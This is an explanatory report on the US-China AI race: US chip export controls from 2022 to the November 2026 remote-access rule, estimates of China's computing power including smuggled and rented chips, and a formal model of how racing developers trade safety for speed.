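# The AI Race Between the United States and China, and Whether Export Restrictions Speed It Up or Slow It Down

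## What is the AI race, and how could an export restriction change its speed?

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China, and between companies in both countries, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Both governments treat AI as a matter of economic strength and national security. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the export to China of advanced AI chips, such as those designed by the American firm Nvidia. It tightened the rules again in November 2026, as The Standard reported in *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. Supporters expect the restrictions to hold China back, while critics say they spur Chinese firms on and make both sides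 hurry.

### Chips, models and their uses

These models consist of very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it to adjust the weights. Inference is running the finished model for users. Both training and inference take so much compute, the processing power of specialised chips, that the supply of chips limits what a developer can do. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached at the time.

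American officials came to treat inference as a target in its own right. In April 2025 they banned the export of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier limits. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, explains in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that officials targeted the H20 because it is a chip for inference, and without inference AI cannot move on from chatbots to systems that reason in many steps or carry out tasks for a user.

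Development means making a more capable model, and deployment means putting a model to use in products, firms or government. A country can be ahead in one and behind in the other. The paper *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), which argues for tighter controls, describes a possible future in which Chinese models remain slightly weaker than American ones but China still gains ground because its firms and agencies adopt AI faster.

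Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter these open-weight models. Chinese labs often do this, and the Chinese government encourages open-source AI in *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a policy translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Open weights help a model spread. They also let users remove the model's safeguards, which Anthropic objects to, though the company adds that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

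### What each side says it wants

American officials describe AI as a race to be won. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Trump himself has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

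Officials have disagreed about what winning the race would mean. In the Biden years, many believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, would gain lasting dominance. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thought winning meant that the world would run on American chips and software. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces both ideas. They lead to opposite chip policies, because selling chips to China would help it in the race to AGI, but refusing to sell them would give up market share. Anthropic holds something close to the Biden-era view and competes with the Chinese labs that the controls constrain. Nvidia favours looser rules and would earn money from the sales.

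Chinese leaders mostly speak of growth and cooperation, as Xi Jinping did at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but their policy is more specific. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it issued guidelines for "AI+", an initiative to bring AI into six broad areas, including science, industry, consumption and government. The guidelines call for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

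### Is it a race?

Even Anthropic, which wants America to stay ahead, says the AI race has no finish line. In a paper, it describes competition on four fronts: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. Anthropic still considers the competition urgent, calling 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and urging Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

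Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that a country that moves faster may not gain a lead at all. Knowledge about AI leaks through publications, staff who change employers, and distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Sometimes a competitor only needs to see that something is possible. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies have leaked slowly. Stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines gave their owners decades-long leads because making them requires factories and skills that nobody can copy from a paper. This exception matters for export restrictions, which limit access to hardware but do not stop ideas from spreading.

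The best argument that the race has a finish line is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. If each generation speeds up the next, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the returns would grow fast enough for this, and expect hardware and electricity to limit progress. The question is unsettled, but a six-month lead would matter much more if leads compound.

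A separate objection is that the two countries may not share a goal, since several scholars doubt that Beijing is pursuing AGI. An article in Transformer notes that the AI+ guidelines don't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" towards general AI. Beijing also hasn't moved to gather the country's compute in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, reads AI+ as a plan to spread applications through the whole economy. The sceptics' sources overlap, though. The Transformer article draws on a paper co-authored by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him when they describe the idea that China is racing to superintelligence as largely an American creation.

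There is also evidence for the opposite reading. The Jamestown Foundation, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that Beijing intends to pursue both wide adoption and AGI. It cites Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A chief executive's ambitions are weak evidence of a government's, but the omission of AGI from a published plan is not strong evidence either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing deliberates behind closed doors, so scholars must infer its intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of its rules. The documents establish that adoption is a priority of the Chinese state, but not how much it would spend on frontier AI if it had the chips.

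American behaviour does not perfectly fit the idea of an all-out race either. Rendall and colleagues observe that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. The tightening of controls in November 2026 somewhat weakens this point.

### Companies and states

Much of the confusion about the AI race comes from treating two rivalries as one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers, staff and investment, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the real race to AGI is this one, between companies mostly headquartered in the United States. The other rivalry, between the United States and China, is over military power, economic weight and the rules that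 other countries will adopt.

The rivalry between the two countries and the rivalry among American companies intensify each other. Companies invoke China when they want something from Washington, and in 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. An export restriction can limit DeepSeek's access to chips, but it doesn't make OpenAI less afraid of Google. If that fear sets the American pace, even a restriction that fully succeeded against China would leave the pace about where it was.

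### Four speeds

An export restriction requires a government licence before listed goods go to listed countries or users. Whether it slows "the race" involves four things, which it may affect differently: how fast Chinese developers improve their models, how fast China puts models to use, how fast American developers progress, and how much time either side gives to safety work (testing, securing and aligning models, and the research behind this).

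Export restrictions directly target Chinese AI development. With fewer chips, a lab can do only smaller training runs and fewer experiments. But scarcity can also push labs to get more out of each chip, and Arbel and Tokson see this pressure as an opening for Chinese firms. What a lab can achieve depends roughly on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a restriction cuts compute to a quarter, efficiency has to rise to four times what it would otherwise have been to make up the loss. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because labs find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute, so a chip shortage holds down both factors. Critics of the restrictions have to show that scarcity raises efficiency by more than the missing experiments lower it.

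Deployment in China could slow because every answer a model gives occupies a chip for a while, so a country short of chips can serve fewer users. But the shortage may also steer effort towards adoption. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale, and that spreading AI through industry suits the country's strengths. If she is right, the emphasis on adoption is partly a result of the restrictions, and so is a poor guide to what Beijing would do without them.

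American developers lose no chips under the rules, so any effect on them is indirect. The restrictions could slow them by reducing American chip companies' sales to China, which help fund the design of the next generation of chips. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, estimates that the disruption will cost the whole industry hundreds of billions of dollars, with the damage unfolding over a decade. Nvidia's very strong earnings in November 2026 show little sign of a shortage of research money so far, at least at that company. Restrictions could also speed up American work through politics. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, Edemilson Paraná's 2026 essay in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes a loop in which American restrictions strengthen China's drive for self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs stronger restrictions and faster development. In this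 account, the escalation can happen even if neither government wants it.

A restriction that widens the American lead could give American developers more time to test models for safety before release. Anthropic warns that closely matched labs would feel pressure to release models without prudent checks. But the same restriction could shorten the time for safety work if it damages relations so badly that the two countries cannot agree on common limits, and each then hurries for fear of the other. Triolo believes that American policy has already blocked progress towards an international safety regime. The governments have still kept talking. In November 2026, the month of the new chip rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a dialogue on "superintelligence" with a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed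 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Slower than what?

"Slower" here means slower than without the restriction. Suppose a Chinese lab reaches a certain level of capability in September, but would have reached it in March with free access to chips. The restriction has then delayed the lab by six months, even if the lab improved faster that year than ever before. Anyone can look up when the lab reached that level, but every claim about the effect of the controls also depends on an estimate of when it would have done so without them.

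Informed people can draw opposite conclusions from the same events. Anthropic asserts that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. An essay by Phenomenal World (2025) considers it no less likely that the restrictions encouraged innovation in China than that they held it back. DeepSeek's R1 model is consistent with both views. Triolo takes it as proof that Chinese firms can build advanced models despite the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whom Triolo quotes, had emphasized the shortage of chips, saying in May 2025 that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had arbitrarily large amounts of compute.

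Other factors also affected the race in these years. Beijing launched its main programmes for a domestic chip industry before the export controls began, so the controls cannot have caused everything that followed. Chinese labs are also short of money. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Part of the American lead would presumably exist without any restrictions. Sheehan also lists obstacles to adoption, including cash-strapped local governments, weak private investment and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses.

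The size of the American lead, which both camps quote most readily, is an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison. The lead can grow because China slows down or because America speeds up, and those are very different events for anyone worried about safety. The particular restriction also matters. The controls of 2022 to 2026 leaked because smugglers carried chips into China and Chinese firms rented computing power in data centres abroad. Anthropic forecasts that tighter rules could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but even if that came true, we would learn little about the effect of the leaky controls.

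## What do the restrictions cover, and how much computing power does China still get?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the US restrictions on chip exports. It decides which goods need a licence, for which countries and companies, and how it will judge applications. It rejects almost all applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve those under "case-by-case review". BIS has changed all of these rules repeatedly since October 2022, usually to stop Chinese buyers from getting around them, but sometimes to allow more sales.

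### How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can carry out per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that American labs used to train many frontier models, carries out about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 × 8 gives the same result, so a manufacturer can't lower the chip's rating by quoting its speed at another precision.

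Researchers estimate a country's compute in a related unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Aqib Zakaria uses this unit in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* but warns that it ignores memory and software, which also affect what a chip can do.

### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

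The first rule, from October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, goods for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The rule covered a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections to other chips.

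A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so a TPP of 4,800 alone now required a licence. It also began to consider TPP per unit of chip area, to catch chips that were smaller but just as advanced. BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS also added 13 Chinese AI chip developers to its Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. Nvidia adapted again and designed the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 is only 15 percent of the H100's, but its fast memory suits it to inference.

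In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to China's ability to make its own chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more chipmaking tools and also high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. A foreign direct product rule extends American licensing requirements to goods foreign companies make abroad with American technology. Without such a rule, the memory restriction would have achieved little, because South Korean firms supply most of this memory.

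The most ambitious rule was never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, with 18 favoured countries at the top, and limited how many chips certain data centre operators could send to each of the others. It also introduced the first control on model weights, which covered the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

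BIS issued several warnings with its May 2025 announcement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers to be suspicious of any data centre, anywhere, that trained models for Chinese companies, since the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning concerned certain uses, and renting chips to Chinese firms for ordinary commercial work remained common.

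### The H20 and the H200

The April 2025 ban on the H20 lasted about three months. The White House allowed Nvidia to sell the chip again that summer, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported at the time. The article put the value of banned chips that had entered China since April at $1 billion.

Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is more than six times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

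Under the rule, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough of the chip, and that making more for China won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for the United States. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. BIS also capped the volume for China at 50 percent of what the seller supplies to American customers. The U.S. government collects a 25 percent tariff on the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

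At the same time, members of Congress were trying to restrict Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the US government was sending mixed signals about what it wanted the controls to achieve.

Far fewer H200s have reached Chinese data centres than the change of policy might suggest. The Hindustan Times reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, and Mint reports that large numbers are said to be sitting in Hong Kong. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

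### Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy H100 chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could usually rent the same chips in another company's data centre there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this on 19 November. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. The law firm WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue it.

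The central provision requires exporters of advanced chips or servers to get a licence if they know the hardware will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100 chips, at 15,800 TPP each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several buildings, because BIS adds up the compute of "linked data centers" that share workloads.

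A cluster of 760 H100s is small. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as useful for frontier training, so the threshold also catches many data centres used for inference. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) points out that the Diffusion Rule was more lenient. Under that rule, a company could have sent a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is loose because the older limit applied to chips shipped in a year, while the new one applies to the compute that Chinese customers can use.

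A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is covered. The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country who uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

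Much depends on what suppliers know about a data centre's customers, and BIS expects them to ask. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Obligations continue after delivery. If a Thai operator bought chips to serve local banks and rented them to a Chinese lab two years later, it would need permission for the new use even though the chips had not moved (National Law Review, 2026).

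Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which is a less specific penalty than a fine. BIS will judge applications case by case and has published no criteria for approving them, so the rule could work as a near-total ban or as a routine approval process.

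The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app or suggests products in an online shop. The data centre must use the exempted computing power for nothing else, the system may not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption matters a great deal for ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains frontier models. DayOne, which operates the two largest data centres with Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance. An inspector would struggle to tell from outside whether a rack of chips is ranking videos or training a language model.

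A separate provision covers any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. This exemption applies only to this provision, so an American cloud company that rents chips in Indonesia to a Chinese customer still needs a licence above 12 million TPP.

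BIS also tightened the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. Foundries and packaging firms could previously clear chips for Chinese designers by certifying the facts themselves, but the new rule removes most of their options for doing so. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that the foundries TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers.

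The rule still has two weaknesses. It covers only foreign data centres, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to deal with this. Its legal basis is also in question, because Congress never passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given it power over cloud services. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS describes the rule as an extension of existing controls and says a licence was already required when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements contestable.

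### How compute reached China despite the rules

Chinese companies get AI compute by buying foreign chips legally, buying Chinese chips, obtaining smuggled chips, or renting chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, tried to add up all four sources. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of the study, gives a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million through remote access (nearly a quarter) and about 900,000 from smuggled chips (a fifth). The institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, and remote access to reach 2.8 million, but it made this forecast before the November rule, while it was still urging Washington to restrict cloud access.

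Smuggling is the hardest part to count because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started with indictments and press investigations, which pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because many cases go undetected, it estimated a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would have been about a third of all Chinese compute at the time. The Institute for Progress estimated a smaller share but more chips, because its figure is for a later date and a much larger total.

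Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling, though customs offices also misclassify goods, which could explain some of it. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, identified a much smaller amount, $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. It counted only shipments whose records named the chip, so its figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The C4ADS report also describes purchases by chains of shell companies and by Chinese research institutions that used small resellers.

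Remote access required no smuggling, because data centre companies bought the chips legally, installed them outside China and rented them out. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, became the centre of this business. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres with suspected Chinese tenants, and about 94 percent of the compute at these sites is in three Johor facilities. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam. By ChinaTalk's count, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

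Using its own model, ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, close to the Institute for Progress's figure. Its April estimate was more than a third. The rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters than most of the chips in China, so they make up a larger share of the compute suitable for training frontier models, about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A rule that ended remote access would therefore hurt frontier developers more than the overall share suggests.

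### Enforcement and pending bills

Enforcement can be slow. In 2024, American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on suspicion that AI chips were reaching China through it. Megaspeed had reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the case. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, when it added the company and six others with a presumption of denial for any licence.

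A listing does not prove that a company broke the law. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Megaspeed says it complies with American restrictions, and that Alibaba called the listing of its Singaporean subsidiary Apex a mistake. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case.

It isn't clear how strictly Commerce will enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote, but some companies have already acted. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. Bankers are reconsidering a plan to finance a Singaporean company's purchase of Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are looking for space in American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious link to China, according to the Hindustan Times.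 A consultant told Mint that middlemen might also lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan.

Congress may add to the rules. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip exports to China, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed such technology. The MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, would press allied countries to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. Bills that Congress does not pass before its new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to start again.

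### Why the estimates of China's compute differ

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how many chips they have. Earlier in 2026, ChinaTalk tried to narrow the range with two independent estimates. Zakaria added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese production and remote access, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. His colleague Nick Corvino started from how much computing power Chinese AI services need and reached the same number.

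The two estimates may agree by accident, as Corvino acknowledges, because one of them depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in operation. Corvino estimated that all inference in China needs about 237,000 H100-equivalents running without pause. He assumed that installed inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which raised the number needed to 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training brought the total to about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all Chinese AI chips are in operation at a given moment, because others are in reserve, in transit or not yet connected. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gave 2.8 million. The result would have been 5.6 million with 10 percent in operation and 1.9 million with 30 percent, and Corvino considers both of these plausible.

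The later figures are higher. The Institute for Progress estimates 4.6 million, and ChinaTalk's November model implies nearly 6 million if 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of the total. Part of the difference is real growth, including the large expansion of the Johor sites in 2026. The rest comes from assumptions about remote access and smuggling, which Zakaria had named as the most uncertain quantities.

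Estimates of the American advantage vary even more because they don't measure the same thing.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Compute installed in the US and all compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | 6x to 12x, depending on policy |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | Compute for training AI, 2026 | About 16x |
| Institute for Progress | AI compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21x to 49x |
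| Institute for Progress | The same, with unrestricted H200 exports | 1.2x to 6.7x |
| Feith | American and Huawei chip output, 2026 | About 40x to 110x |

The largest ratios of American to Chinese computing power come from comparing a single year's production. The Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites these figures in an argument about American dominance. They are an accurate measure of Huawei's weakness, but they leave out the chips that China has already accumulated, bought abroad, smuggled or rented. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, includes all of these, so its ratios are much lower.

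The estimates also depend on the numerical precision used to compare chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the H200 cannot. A researcher who assumes that developers will use 4-bit numbers widely counts more computing power for Blackwell chips, most of which are in American hands. This choice alone accounts for the range from 21x to 49x. The huge effect of unrestricted H200 sales also depends on China buying as many as it could, which Beijing's import barriers make doubtful for now.

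These ratios don't measure whether the chips work together. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would profit from looser rules, has argued that China can combine more of its weaker chips because it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that Chinese AI chips are both weaker and scarcer than American ones. Chinese companies, which compete fiercely with one another, would have to pool their chips more than any American lab does. One of China's largest data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by the Hindustan Times.

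### What tighter or looser rules would do to the gap

ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the November rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would cause a delay of five or six months, roughly the figure in the article's title. The estimate depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants, how broadly it reads the recommender exemption and how much compute China still gets through intermediaries. Chinese models could fall behind by less than Chinese compute does if their developers can still learn from American models.

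Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on 2 December 2026, compares two policies the United States might adopt. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the government and Congress shut down remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Goujon and Reynolds consider both a slow and a fast expansion of Chinese chip production under each policy.

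| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Tight enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Tight enforcement doubles the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x, leaving Chinese firms with about 8 percent as much compute as the United States instead of 17 percent. The transactional scenario also starts slightly above 6x, probably because it too assumes that Washington closes the smuggling routes and stops unregulated renting. Goujon and Reynolds consider both steps necessary under either policy, since China has little reason to accept a supervised arrangement while an unsupervised one is available.

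American policy will affect the 2030 gap in computing power most if China fails to expand its own chip production. In that case, tight enforcement raises the gap from 5x to 17x. If China succeeds, the same enforcement raises it only from 3x to 5x. The scenarios combine each policy with each rate of production growth, but policy and growth may not be independent, because China has more reason to make its own chips if it can't buy or rent American ones. If tight enforcement makes fast growth more likely, the 17x outcome is less likely than it appears in the table.

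Goujon and Reynolds think that fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably keep Washington between the two policies. They expect Beijing to continue pursuing self-reliance whatever the United States decides.

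## Why would a race lead a developer to cut safety work?

A wider gap in computing power improves safety only if it changes how developers behave. Researchers have studied this with formal models in which a few imagined developers divide their effort between safety and speed. The models contain very little data about real AI companies, so researchers can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is, only to identify what a claim about the race has to assume.

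### The lead and the enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later researchers have extended. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and going from complete safety to none raises its score by one point.

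Only the winner builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI succeeds rather than causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

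Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win the race and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its payoff is the leader's chance of success times the value of a rival's success, or s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays if

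s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e.

The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the second team would reduce its own safety and win. A lower level would only make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and explain that at this level the prize no longer outweighs the extra risk for the second team.

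With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is half as large, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In the second case, the rival gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to accept a safety level of 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3, and it gets the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5) by letting the leader win.

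In this model, the leader cuts safety even though it expects to win, because taking more care could let the second team overtake it. The size of the lead is the amount of safety a rival would have to give up to catch up, so it can't be converted directly into months or chips.

### What the formula implies for export restrictions

A restriction could raise the leader's safety by lengthening the American lead and lower it by making China more hostile. It makes an incautious leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. If it doubles both, safety doesn't change. For example, a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.5, and so does a lead of 0.4 with an enmity of 0.8. This is an inference from the model, since Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss export restrictions.

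The model caps enmity at 1, so the effect of a restriction depends partly on how high enmity already is. If it is already 0.8, it can rise by at most 25 percent, and any restriction that extends the lead by more than 25 percent will improve safety. A supporter of tight controls could therefore argue that relations are already too bad for the controls to do much further harm. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1 if a team preferred a disaster to its rival's victory, but they leave this case out.

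To make the leader safer, a restriction also has to weaken the team in second place. Δ is the gap in capability between the first and second teams, whatever country they are in. Suppose two American labs have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and a Chinese lab has 0.7. Cutting the Chinese lab to 0.4 leaves Δ at 0.1, so the leader is no safer than before.

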